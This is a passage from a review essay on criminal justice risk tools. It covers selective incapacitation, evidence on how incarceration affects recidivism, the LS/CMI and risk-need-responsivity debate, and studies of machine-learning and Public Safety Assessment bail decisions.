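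The comparison with current sentences is weaker than it looks. Visher reports that the scale's 51% falls to 45% under the definitions of low, medium and high that RAND had used to choose the items. Judges were also mostly punishing the offence, not trying to rank men by their yearly robberies. The minimum terms don't meet the objection that sentences lack an upper limit. Still, the point about existing practice has some force, since judges without a score would go on making their own forecasts.

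### What prison does to later offending

The crimes-averted formula stops at the prison gate. If *λ*′ is the person's yearly rate after release and *F* is the number of years he remains active, a fuller version is

net crimes averted = *λT* − (*λ*′ − *λ*)*F*

Greenwood and Abrahamse assumed that prison does not change later offending, so they set the last term to zero. Suppose a man who commits 10 robberies a year serves two extra years and stays active for five years after release. The extra time prevents 20 robberies. If prison raises his later rate to 12 a year, he commits 10 more robberies than he otherwise would have, and the net number prevented falls to 10. If a course in prison lowers his rate to 6, the net number prevented rises to 40, half of them through rehabilitation.

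They had some evidence for their assumption. In a California trial, researchers randomly chose some of about 1,100 prisoners for release six months early. Within two years of release, between 43% and 52% of the early group had got into trouble again, compared with between 36% and 44% of the others (95% confidence intervals). Longer terms didn't seem to make these men worse. Greenwood and Abrahamse concluded from the wider literature that prison prolongs some criminal careers and shortens others, and that the effects roughly cancel out.

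Randomised trials of prison terms are rare, and comparing people who were and weren't imprisoned is misleading because judges imprison people who were already more likely to reoffend. Researchers now mostly rely on two situations in which similar defendants get different sentences. Some courts assign cases to judges at random, so similar defendants can face strict or lenient judges. Some states use sentencing grids, in which one more point for past convictions can mean prison instead of probation.

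Loeffler and Nagin, in *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism* (2022), reviewed studies of both kinds. Most found that prison after conviction had little effect on reoffending, though detention before trial usually increased it. The few studies that found less reoffending after prison came mostly from places that emphasise rehabilitation programmes, and the few that found more came from places that don't. Petrich et al. (2021), in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending*, pooled 116 studies and found that custody had no effect or slightly increased reoffending. Many of the older ones adjusted for only a few differences between the groups, so the slight increase may not be real.

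The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, points out that Loeffler and Nagin looked at whether people went to prison, not how long they stayed, while Greenwood's proposal was mainly about length. *How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2021) covers both, using two decades of records from North Carolina. Someone convicted of first-degree burglary there is 30 percentage points more likely to go to prison with five criminal history points than with four. The extra point can depend on whether a court dealt with two old misdemeanours in the same week or in consecutive weeks.

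A year of incarceration reduced the chance of a new arrest within five years of sentencing by 6.65 percentage points, or 13%, and the chance of returning to prison by 29%. Those five years include the time in prison, so incapacitation may account for much of the reduction. From the third year to the eighth, people who had gone to prison offended at the same monthly rate as those who had not gone. On this evidence, *λ*′ was about equal to *λ*, as RAND had assumed.

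The evidence on sentence length is less clear. Rose and Shem-Tov found that the first year in prison reduced the chance of reincarceration about twice as much as the second or third did, which counts against reserving cells for a few very long terms. They calculate that shorter terms for more people could lower reincarceration at no extra cost. But they also found the largest effects among the people whom judges punish most severely, which counts in favour of being selective.

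Newer studies suggest that the people with the worst records may change least. *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions* (Jordan, Karger and Neal, 2023) used 70,581 felony cases that Chicago's courts assigned to judges at random. In borderline cases, prison produced large and lasting reductions in reoffending among first offenders, but for repeat offenders the reduction did not last. *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2024) compared prison with conviction without incarceration in Virginia and found only a short-run fall in reoffending, as incapacitation would produce. A scale that gives points for earlier convictions and confinement picks out repeat offenders, so these results suggest that Greenwood's policy would prevent crimes during the sentence but few after release.

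Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, is more pessimistic. He reanalysed the data behind eight studies, found serious problems in seven, and estimated that imprisoning fewer Americans would have no net effect on crime outside prison. For that to be true, prison would have to cause as much crime after release as it prevents during the sentence. He calls the estimate uncertain, and the North Carolina results don't fit it well.

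RAND's assumption of zero now looks reasonable for the average American prisoner, but it is a poor guide to what prisons could do, since the better results come mostly from places that put effort into rehabilitation. An official who plans with a formula that sets the last term to zero will calculate no return from spending money on a prison course.

### Whether prediction displaced treatment

In *The New Penology* (1992), Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon treated selective incapacitation as a sign of a broader change. They argued that officials, who had once tried to diagnose and reform individuals, were coming to sort people into risk groups and manage each group as cheaply as possible. Greenwood's proposal fits this description closely, because it treats sentencing as a way to allocate cells and can be applied without knowing why a man robs.

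Bernard Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007) adds a mechanism, the ratchet. In a hypothetical example, a group makes up 20% of the population and commits 40 of every 100 crimes. If police solve a tenth of all crimes, the group accounts for 4 of 10 convictions. If police then concentrate on the group and solve 6 of its 40 crimes, but only 4 of the other 60, it accounts for 6 of 10 convictions although its behaviour hasn't changed. A score built on the new records will rate its members as even riskier. The seven-item scale could have a similar effect, since four of its items record earlier convictions or confinement. A man who leaves prison after a long term and is soon arrested again gets a point for his time in prison.

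Statistical prediction may have hastened the decline of rehabilitation, but it is unlikely to have started it. Illinois was using statistical tables for parole decisions in the 1930s, when release was supposed to depend on reform, so prediction and treatment coexisted for decades. The Salient Factor Score came into use while faith in treatment was fading. By 1982, Greenwood and Abrahamse were describing a justice system already "deprived of rehabilitation as an organizing theme", and they thought that desert influenced sentences more than anything else. Using prediction to decide whom to confine was an attempt to fill the gap that rehabilitation had left.

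The ratchet explains how a system could keep confirming its own predictions, but not why officials gave up on treatment. Feeley and Simon's account also has trouble explaining risk-and-needs tools, which were meant to direct treatment and had begun to appear about two years before Greenwood's report.

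## The Level of Service Inventory: a score meant to direct treatment

The belief that treatment had failed, which Greenwood shared, owed much to a 1970s review in which Robert Martinson and his colleagues examined more than 230 evaluations. The review is remembered for the conclusion that "nothing works", but the Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta point out in their guide for Public Safety Canada that 50 to 60% of those evaluations had found treatment effective, about the same share as in earlier reviews. Andrews and Bonta wanted to know what the successful programmes had in common, and they built tools to apply the answer.

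The best known of these are the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) and its 2004 successor, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI). Their developers meant the scores to be used to decide who gets treatment and for what, which makes these tools the hardest to reconcile with the claim that risk scores serve only confinement.

### From interview to case plan

An assessor completes the LS/CMI after interviewing the person, who must be at least 16. The form has 124 items and takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's profile of the tool, *Level of Service / Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*. The risk score comes from the 43 items in the first section, which the developers condensed from the 54 items of the LSI-R, according to a University of Cincinnati overview.

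The 43 items cover eight areas, which the publisher lists in MHS's *Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (2024). One is criminal history. The other seven are criminogenic needs, dynamic factors that the authors believe contribute to offending. Public Safety Canada's guide matches each need with goals for treatment:

| Need | Typical signs | Goal of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial pattern | Impulsive, restless, quick to anger | Self-control, anger management |
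| Attitudes | Excuses for crime, hostility to the law | Answering the excuses, building a law-abiding identity |
| Companions | Criminal friends, few others | New friends and associates |
| Alcohol and drugs | Abuse of either | Less use, alternatives to it |
| Family | Poor relationships, poor parental supervision | Parenting skills, warmth |
| School and work | Poor performance, little satisfaction | Study and work skills |
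| Leisure | Few law-abiding pastimes | Hobbies and sports |

On scales of this kind, each problem a person has usually adds one point. The total indicates how much help the person should get, and the scores in separate areas indicate what kind. Suppose two men have the same total, but one got most of his points for drinking and unemployment, and the other for his friends and the excuses he makes for stealing. Both should get the same amount of help, but the first might get alcohol treatment and job training, and the second a course on attitudes and help finding different friends.

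The ten remaining sections are for planning and managing the case. The full tool also covers matters outside the eight scored areas, such as mental health, living situation and whether the person has been a victim. Staff can repeat the assessment to see whether the plan is working, and the score can fall as well as rise.

### Risk, need and responsivity

Andrews, Bonta and Robert Hoge first formally set out the risk-need-responsivity (RNR) doctrine, named for its three principles, in 1990. The risk principle reserves the most intensive help for the highest-risk people. The need principle directs programmes towards criminogenic needs and away from problems that the three researchers consider weakly related to crime, such as low self-esteem. They warn that raising self-esteem without changing attitudes may just produce "confident criminals".

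The responsivity principle concerns how to treat people. Its general part calls for cognitive-behavioural methods, in which people practise noticing and changing the thoughts and habits that get them into trouble, and for staff who are warm but also set a clear example. Its specific part calls for adapting the programme to the person. For example, a mother may need child care before she can attend, and someone who reads poorly will get little from a workbook.

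Bonta et al., in *A quasi-experimental evaluation of an intensive rehabilitation supervision program*, studied a Canadian programme whose results illustrate how much can depend on whether a high score leads to treatment or to custody. Public Safety Canada gives these reoffending rates:

| Group | Without intensive treatment | With intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 15% | 32% |
| High risk | 51% | 32% |

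Going by the table, treatment could have cut the high-risk people's rate by 19 percentage points, but a judge who saw only the 51% might reasonably conclude that they were too dangerous to release. Treatment also appears to have raised the low-risk people's rate by 17 points, perhaps because it disrupted their work and family life or put them among people with longer records. If treatment had these effects, ranking people by risk would also have ranked the two groups correctly by how much treatment would help them. But the researchers did not assign people to treatment at random, so some of the differences may come from who was in each group.

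The pattern is weaker on average. Across 374 tests, treatment was associated with a 10% difference in reoffending among high-risk people and about 3% among low-risk people. Even so, agencies often favour low-risk people for treatment because they cooperate more readily.

The doctrine also covers where treatment should happen. Bonta and Andrews report that programmes following all three principles are associated with a difference in reoffending of 35 percentage points in the community and 17 in custody. Taken at face value, those figures support giving many high scorers intensive help outside prison, which is nearly the reverse of what Greenwood proposed for them.

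### Whether the programmes reduce reoffending

Most of those figures come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In 1990 Andrews, Bonta and four colleagues pooled 154 results from 80 studies of programmes and sanctions. They sorted the programmes by how well each followed the three principles. The 54 results for "appropriate" treatment averaged a 53% reduction in reoffending, according to Bonta et al. A later version of the analysis covered 294 tests.

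These effects are very large, and there are two reasons to doubt them. First, many of the underlying studies compared people who took a programme with people who did not, without random assignment. People who sign up for a programme and finish it may already have decided to stop offending. Second, the people who developed the doctrine did much of the research. Bonta and Andrews themselves report that programmes in ordinary use achieve about half the effect of the demonstration projects.

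Randomised trials deal with the first problem. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism*, found 29 of them, with 9,443 participants in seven countries. They expressed the effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference and lower numbers mean less reoffending in the treated group. The last column of this table converts each ratio into a reoffending rate for treated people, supposing that half of untreated people reoffend:

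| Trials | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Rate if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 0.72 | 0.56 to 0.92 | 42% |
| At least 50 people treated | 0.87 | 0.68 to 1.11 | 47% |
| At least 100 people treated | 0.90 | 0.71 to 1.14 | 47% |
| Cognitive-behavioural, at least 50 treated | 1.00 | 0.69 to 1.44 | 50% |
| Therapeutic communities, two trials | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.91 | 39% |

The effect is smaller in larger trials, probably because small trials vary a lot by chance and researchers and journals are more likely to publish favorable results. Beaudry and colleagues found statistical signs of this publication bias, and correcting for it moved the overall ratio from 0.72 to 0.86. The results of the larger trials are compatible with either no effect or a useful one.

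This was a test of psychological treatment in prison generally, not of RNR specifically. Some of the treatments, such as music therapy in Norway and a programme for American boys that lasted three Saturday mornings, seem unlike anything an LS/CMI-based plan would include. But cognitive-behavioural treatment is the method RNR recommends, and only one of the six larger trials of it found a significant reduction.

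The two trials with the best results involved therapeutic communities, units where prisoners live together and take part in each other's treatment. Both offered voluntary help after release. In one, 42% of the graduates who took up this help returned to custody, compared with 86% of those who did not. Motivation may explain much of that gap, since people chose whether to take the help, but Beaudry and colleagues think that treatment in prison may fail without follow-up after release. Courses on thinking skills, for example, do not help people find housing or work.

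Koehler and Lösel (2025) reviewed 53 meta-analyses in *A meta-evaluative synthesis of the effects of custodial and community-based offender rehabilitation*. On average, treatment reduced reoffending both in custody and in the community. For most groups the reduction was larger in the community, as Bonta and Andrews had said, but custodial programmes gave more consistent results.

Seena Fazel, who also worked on the review of prison trials, examined 26 meta-analyses with Hurton and other colleagues in *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model* (2024). They judged most of the evidence inconsistent and of low quality, and advised against introducing RNR anywhere new. They also noted that Andrews, Bonta and their co-author Stephen Wormith have held rights in the tools and reportedly receive royalties, but consistently fail to disclose this in their articles. The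 largest effects for both the need principle and general responsivity came from reviews that the developers had co-written.

McGuire, Seto and colleagues, who had no part in developing RNR, call these conclusions unjustified in *Significantly off target*. All 32 odds ratios they count in the review's charts favour the RNR principles, and 24 are statistically distinguishable from no effect. They also cite a 2007 review of 58 studies of cognitive-behavioural programmes, which found a 25% reduction in reoffending and no significant difference between the 19 randomised experiments and the rest. They argue that critics should demonstrate authorship bias rather than presume it, since people who invent a programme may run it more carefully, but admit that this may not be a strong argument. *Moderators of Sexual Recidivism as Indicator of Treatment Effectiveness*, a meta-analysis covering 30,394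 people, found that the measured effect of treatment for sexual offending varied significantly with the study authors' involvement.

Both groups agree that there are too few randomised trials. McGuire and colleagues reply that courts often cannot assign people with serious convictions to an untreated group, and that withdrawing RNR would mean going back to something with less evidence behind it. These seem fair reasons to keep using RNR, but not to believe in a 35-point effect. On the evidence, good programmes in the community probably reduce reoffending by a modest amount, and most prison courses, as prisons now run them, probably do little.

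### Whether the needs are causes

A programme could work even if the theory behind it were wrong. The case plan assumes a chain:

programme → smaller need → less reoffending

Fazel and colleagues accuse the RNR literature of taking the second step for granted because the needs predict reoffending.

They also report how well tools that reflect the need principle predict reoffending. The pooled AUC was 0.67, or 0.64 after they left out reviews by the tools' own developers. McGuire and colleagues object that this does not test the need principle. The tools included a version of Static-99, which has no changeable items. Many items on the LSI-R also concern the past, and a single total does not measure any particular need. They argue that a proper test would measure whether needs change and what happens to reoffending when they do.

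Bonta and Andrews cite five studies, from 1984 to 2007, in which changes in scores on risk-and-needs tools were associated with changes in reoffending. These studies provide better evidence than a single score because they follow people as their circumstances change, but they do not establish a cause. Suppose 100 men on parole use drugs, and 20 of them stop and then reoffend less than the others. Stopping may have reduced their offending, or they may have become fathers or grown tired of prison and would have offended less anyway.

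The difference matters for what a drug programme can achieve. If the programme makes the men stop, then

fall in reoffending = share of people who lose the need because of the programme × effect of the need on reoffending

Suppose that 60% of men who use drugs reoffend, compared with 40% of men who don't, and that drug use causes the whole gap. A programme that gets 20 of every 100 drug users to stop would then reduce the group's reoffending rate from 60% to 56% (0.20 × 20 = 4 percentage points). If drug use causes none of the gap, the same programme would not change the rate, although the men's scores would fall by just as much.

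Telling those two cases apart takes a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 56%, researchers would need about 2,400 people in each group. The largest trial in the review by Beaudry and colleagues followed up 2,125 people across both groups. So the disappointing results from prisons do not rule out the needs as causes. A course may appear to fail because it treats the wrong thing, treats the right thing badly, or was tested in a trial too small to detect a modest benefit.

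Programmes aimed at criminogenic needs seem to have better results than those aimed at other problems. Bonta and Andrews give an average difference of 19% in reoffending for the former and a slight increase, about 1%, for the latter. Fazel and colleagues found odds ratios from 1.1 to 2.7 in favour of programmes that address needs (scored so that numbers above 1 are good). But programmes that target needs may also have better staff, more hours or more willing participants. To show that the need itself matters, researchers would have to assign people at random, measure the need before and after, and check whether reoffending fell because the need did. The last step is difficult because they can't randomly assign people to respond to a course.

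The list of needs is therefore best treated as a set of reasonable guesses, some more plausible than others. It is much easier to see how an expensive heroin habit leads to theft than how a lack of hobbies does.

### When a need becomes a reason for control

Kelly Hannah-Moffat, a Canadian sociologist, has a different objection, which would hold even if every need were a cause of offending. She argues that risk-and-needs tools blur the line between what a person lacks and the danger they pose. Poverty or a history of abuse might once have been a reason for sympathy or help, but when an assessor records it as a need linked to offending, it can become a reason for closer supervision and more conditions. Much of her work concerns women in Canadian prisons, many of whom have been victims of violence.

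She distinguishes these tools from the static scales. In a passage that Barabas and colleagues quote, she and Paula Maurutto describe risk in purely predictive assessment as a strategy that "incapacitates and manages but never produces productive transformations". Risk-and-needs tools assume that people can change, but she worries that the state then claims the authority to change them and treats a failure to change as a further sign of risk.

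Two women with identical criminal records can receive different scores. If one has a job and a supportive family, and the other has neither and drinks, the second woman will score higher. A probation officer who follows the risk principle will then see her more often and require more of her. If she misses appointments because she cannot afford the bus, a court may treat the absences as violations and send her to jail. The first woman faces less of this risk because she has fewer appointments to miss. In the early 1980s, Andrews called the tool the Level of Supervision Inventory, and supervision can mean both help and surveillance.

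In Public Safety Canada's guide, Bonta and Andrews respond to objections like Hannah-Moffat's, though they do not name her. They distinguish criminogenic needs from personal distress, poor health and mental disorder, which they count as minor needs. Staff may still address these minor needs, for their own sake or because severe anxiety would stop someone from following a course, but they are not the main targets of treatment. The wider doctrine calls for respectful, humane services and for relying on help instead of harsher penalties. In *Rehabilitating Criminal Justice Policy and Practice*, Andrews and Bonta attack thirty years of "get tough" policy for filling prisons without reducing reoffending. They also consider it unfair for a tool to ignore how people change.

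Under RNR, past abuse is not supposed to raise anyone's risk score on its own, and the LS/CMI's eight scored areas do not include victimization. But this invites the complaint that a woman whose offending began with abuse will get help with her attitudes but not with the abuse. Poverty is harder to keep out of the score. Unemployment counts directly, and the older LSI-R also added points for money problems and unstable housing.

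The rest of the reply depends on what agencies do. Under the doctrine, officials should respond to a high score with treatment, but an agency can buy the tool without paying for the programmes. Bonta and Andrews acknowledge that conflicting policies, poorly trained staff and assessments that become less accurate over time all make this harder. If an agency has no places on a drug course, its officers can still use the score to set reporting requirements or recommend custody. People with unmet needs would then face more control than under a scale based only on criminal records, and they would have little chance of getting the treatment that was meant to justify asking about those needs.

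## Bail in New York City: detention as the only decision modelled

The Level of Service tools are for convicted people, whom the state therefore claims some right to change. A bail judge has to decide quickly whether people who may be innocent will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested whether a machine-learning model could make that choice better than New York City's judges. In their simulation, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They gave the model only two options, jail and release, so they could not have found that a defendant needed anything else.

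### What a judge may consider before trial

The law partly explains the short list of options. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets a judge detain a defendant if no conditions of release would reasonably assure that he comes to court and that other people are safe. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), two defendants argued that holding them for crimes they might commit was punishment without a trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, treating the detention as a way of managing a danger rather than as punishment. It relied on the law's safeguards, including a hearing at which the government must prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence.

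A court may therefore hold an unconvicted defendant because he is likely to flee or hurt someone, but not because a rehabilitation programme would help him, since nobody has yet proved that he did anything that needs correcting. Federal law lets a judge make drug treatment a condition of release, but only to get the defendant to court or keep other people safe.

This weakens the complaint that bail tools neglect rehabilitation as an aim. They are still open to the narrower complaint that they neglect help for defendants as a means to the aims the law does allow.

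Unlike federal law, New York law in the years that Kleinberg and colleagues studied directed judges to consider the risk of flight but not danger. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) likewise describes the city's judges as basing their decisions on whether defendants would fail to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues' choice of failure to appear as their target variable therefore came mostly from the legislature.

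### The model and its objective

The study covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The model used each defendant's current charge, criminal record, past missed hearings and age, but not race.

The model was a set of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree splits people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a defendant has missed court before and whether he is under 25, and gives everyone in the same group the same prediction. The algorithm builds a small tree, then adds more trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The final estimate combines the predictions of all the trees. Unlike a points scale, this method can give a missed hearing more weight for some defendants than for others.

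Judges' decisions often conflicted with the model's risk rankings. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

To turn the predictions into decisions, let *p*ᵢ be defendant *i*'s predicted chance of missing court if released. Let *d*ᵢ be 1 if the judge jails him and 0 if not, and let *K* be the number of people to be jailed. The task is to choose the *d*ᵢ that

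minimise Σ (1 − *d*ᵢ) *p*ᵢ, subject to Σ *d*ᵢ = *K*

A jailed defendant adds nothing to the first sum, because he cannot miss a hearing. The solution is to rank the defendants by risk and jail the top *K*. If a released defendant had a higher risk than a jailed one, swapping them would reduce the expected number of missed hearings without using another cell.

The calculation uses only *p*ᵢ, so it doesn't account for how a month in jail would affect a defendant or how likely he would be to come to court if he had a lift.

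### Outcomes that nobody saw

It is hard to show that the model does better than the judges, because bail records include outcomes only for released defendants. Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record could make the model look better than it is, since judges see things that are missing from the data. For example, a judge may have had a good reason to treat two defendants with identical records differently if one's family came to court or one swore at the clerk.

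Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court, so jailing ten more people prevented two missed hearings.

Suppose the model ranks the 90 people whom the lenient judge released, and the ten riskiest are jailed instead. If six of those ten were among the 14 who missed court, that leaves 80 people released and eight missed hearings, compared with 12 for the strict judge. The calculation uses only recorded outcomes, so nobody has to guess whether a defendant whom a judge actually jailed would have missed court.

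The method can only add detentions to those a lenient judge ordered, so it cannot test what would happen if the model released someone whom even lenient judges jailed. The headline figures come from a fuller simulation in which the model re-ranked all defendants, and for this Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released. They conclude that the gains remain large after allowing for information that judges might have seen and the model lacked.

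"Crime" in the headline figures is shorthand for failure to appear. For 1,000 defendants with the city's average rates, the results come to roughly this:

| Who decides | People jailed | People who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 112 |
| Model, jailing as many people as the judges | 264 | 84 |
| Model, allowing as many missed hearings as the judges | 153 | 112 |

Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the model did better on missed hearings by doing worse on other outcomes that judges cared about. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These results come from a simulation in which the model's ranking decides every case.

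New York City later introduced its own tool, which city officials call a "release assessment". *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* describes the five-year, $2.7 million process that led to it. At one hearing, a defence lawyer pointed out that his client had a perfect score, and the judge released the man without bail.

### Bail as a prediction policy problem

The case for treating bail as a forecast rests on an earlier paper by three of the same researchers and Ziad Obermeyer. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, write the payoff from a decision as π(*X*₀, *Y*), where *X*₀ is the action and *Y* is an outcome such as rain. Changing the action changes the payoff by

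dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ (*Y*) + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*₀)

The first term on the right is the direct value of the action, which depends on the outcome and so requires a prediction. The second term covers the action's effect on the outcome, which is zero in the umbrella example. A rain dance, by contrast, has value only through its effect on the rain, so a forecast does not help decide whether to hold one.

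Their worked example is hip or knee replacement. Patients spend months recovering and then benefit for years, so the operation is futile for someone who will soon die of something else. Among about 98,000 American patients who had the surgery in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months afterwards. A model trained on insurance claims could have identified many of them in advance, and surgeons could have operated on others instead.

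Even here, the researchers had to consider the effects of the operation. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. They also checked whether the patients most likely to die had the most to gain from it, and found no sign of this in records such as visits for joint pain. They name bail as another prediction problem, but the short paper includes no similar checks for it.

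Bail fits the formula if *Y* is defined as what the defendant would do if released. Jailing him doesn't change what he would have done, so the second term is zero. This definition is legitimate and makes the problem much easier, but it treats release as a single fixed option and ignores anything that happens after the case ends.

The strongest argument for this approach is that a judge has to decide today, often with jail and release as the only real choices. If the judge's forecast is poor, some people who would have come to court go to jail. Better predictions would help them even in a city that offers no services.

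### Putting a price on detention

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, let the number of people in jail vary. Their rule weighs the violent crimes that detention prevents against the social and economic costs of detaining people. With *Y* = 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and *d*(*X*) for the chance that the rule detains someone with characteristics *X*, the quantity to maximise is

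*u* = E[*Y* × *d*(*X*)] − *c* × E[*d*(*X*)]

Here *c* is how bad it is to detain one person, measured in violent crimes. If *c* is 0.2, detaining five people is as bad as one violent crime. The best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is above *c*.

Kleinberg and colleagues fix the number of jail places and find the risk cut-off that fills them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues instead set how much crime a detention must prevent to be justified, which determines how many people are detained. In both models, the court detains everyone above a single level of risk.

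Corbett-Davies and colleagues write mainly about race. Using data from Broward County, Florida, they show that several popular definitions of fairness require different cut-offs for black and white defendants, and that using different cut-offs can substantially reduce public safety. A single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard but can produce stark racial disparities.

They call *u* "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects, and they assume for simplicity that every detention costs the same. They also acknowledge at the outset that a court might give released defendants social services, or might do better to replace detention with supervision in the community.

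Neither option appears in the formula, and adding one changes the rule a good deal. Let *p* be a defendant's chance of a violent crime on plain release, *q* his chance if he is released with services, and *s* the cost of the services in the same units as *c*. Compared with plain release,

value of detention = *p* − *c*

value of services = *p* − *q* − *s*

Detention is better than services only if *q* + *s* is greater than *c*. The original risk, *p*, cancels out of this comparison, so it cannot determine the choice between detention and services, though it still helps to decide whether to intervene at all.

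Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk, *c* is 0.20 and *s* is 0.03. Detention is then worth 0.10 for either man. Services would lower the first man's risk to 12%, so they are worth 0.15 and are the better choice for him. They would lower the second man's risk only to 25%, so they are worth 0.02 and detention is the better choice. An ordinary risk score is the same for both men, so a court with a cut-off of 20% would detain them both.

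There is some evidence that courts use scores differently when they have a third option. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a study in Virginia in which researchers randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants handled by those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released before trial, and those released were on average less risky than those released by other agencies.

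### What detention does afterwards

Barabas and colleagues argue that a bail decision is an intervention. If they are right, defendants who go to jail should have different outcomes from similar defendants who do not, and the differences should last beyond the trial.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) looked for such differences in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*. They too compared strict and lenient judges, using court and tax records from Philadelphia and Miami. Detention raised the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. A man in jail may accept a plea deal to get home this week, even if he might have won at trial. Three to four years after the bail hearing, detained defendants were about 9 percentage points less likely to have a job in the formal economy.

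Detention prevented missed hearings and new offences before trial. But it increased offending afterwards, and the two effects on crime roughly cancelled out.

Barabas and colleagues rely on *The Heavy Costs of High Bail* (Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman, 2016), a study of money bail in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh that used the same method. Requiring money bail raised the likelihood of conviction by 12% and reoffending by 6 to 9%. The rise in reoffending fits Loeffler and Nagin's findings on pretrial detention.

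So a bail decision does change what happens later, and the comparison with an umbrella fails. This is only a limited problem for the New York study. Studies of strict and lenient judges measure the effects of detention only for borderline defendants, about whom judges disagree. Among the riskiest defendants, detention may still prevent more crime than it causes. A court could also allow for the average later harm by raising *c*, and so detain fewer people, although a single *c* would still treat the harm as the same for everyone.

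Kleinberg and colleagues describe two uses for a better forecast, reducing missed hearings or jailing fewer people, but their model doesn't determine which is better. If detaining borderline defendants leads to more guilty pleas, less employment and no net reduction in crime, jailing fewer people looks clearly better. Of the 1,000 defendants in the table, about 111 more would wait for trial at home, with no more missed hearings than before.

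### The Public Safety Assessment in court

The New York figures describe what a model could do if judges followed it. Researchers have tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, in randomised trials with real judges, who can ignore it.

Its three scores use nine factors: age, whether the current charge is violent, any pending charge, earlier convictions for a misdemeanor, a felony or a violent crime, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence of incarceration. The scoring is the same everywhere, but the recommendation to the judge comes from the local Release Conditions Matrix, which the trials call a Decision Making Framework.

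Supporters of the PSA see it as a way to get people out of jail. They have mostly promoted it as a replacement for cash bail, under which a poor defendant who poses a low risk may stay in jail while a richer, higher-risk defendant pays and leaves.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff numbered each case as it came in. If the last digit was even, they gave the PSA printout to the court commissioner deciding the case, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that commissioners do not have to follow the recommendation. They could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying a deposit.

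In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They counted a decision as wrong if an official released someone who then missed court or was arrested, or set cash bail for someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but the trial makes it possible to compare how often it happened in the two groups.

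Because case numbers determined who got the PSA, the groups with and without it should contain about the same share of people who would behave if released. Officials either release such a person, and can see that he behaves, or set unnecessary bail. If the PSA raises the number of people who are released and behave by ten per thousand, it must lower the number given unnecessary bail by the same amount, even though nobody can identify those ten people.

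The PSA did not make decisions significantly more accurate. Officials who saw its recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% among those who didn't see it, but they required cash bail about as often (25.6% of cases, compared with 25.2%). Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that always following the recommendation would have been less accurate than the officials' decisions at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent offence. This was largely because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have done so. Letting a large language model decide would also have led to worse decisions.

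The Dane County result may not contradict the New York study, because the two made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues matched their model to the judges on either the number of people jailed or the number of missed hearings. The Dane County recommendation called for cash bail in 36% of cases, far more than the officials did. Its poor results may therefore be partly due to where local officials set the cut-offs, rather than how well the scores rank people. The New York model also used far more inputs than Dane County's nine-factor scale.

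A newer trial in Utah had a different result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Judges who did not see the PSA released 18% of defendants without cash bail, although it would have recommended this for 66%. Judges who saw it released 24% without cash bail.

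So the same scores came with a harsher recommendation than officials in Wisconsin would have chosen and a milder one than judges in Utah would have chosen. This is good evidence for the defenders' view that a score doesn't commit a court to confinement. The size of the change also fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's finding that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial decisions.

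The comparisons in the trials provide less evidence about helping people. Officials in Dane County could also order monitoring, drug testing or stay-away orders, but Ben-Michael and colleagues left these out of their analysis. Their measure of accuracy has the same gap as the New York objective, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on release, whether or not bail would have stopped them.

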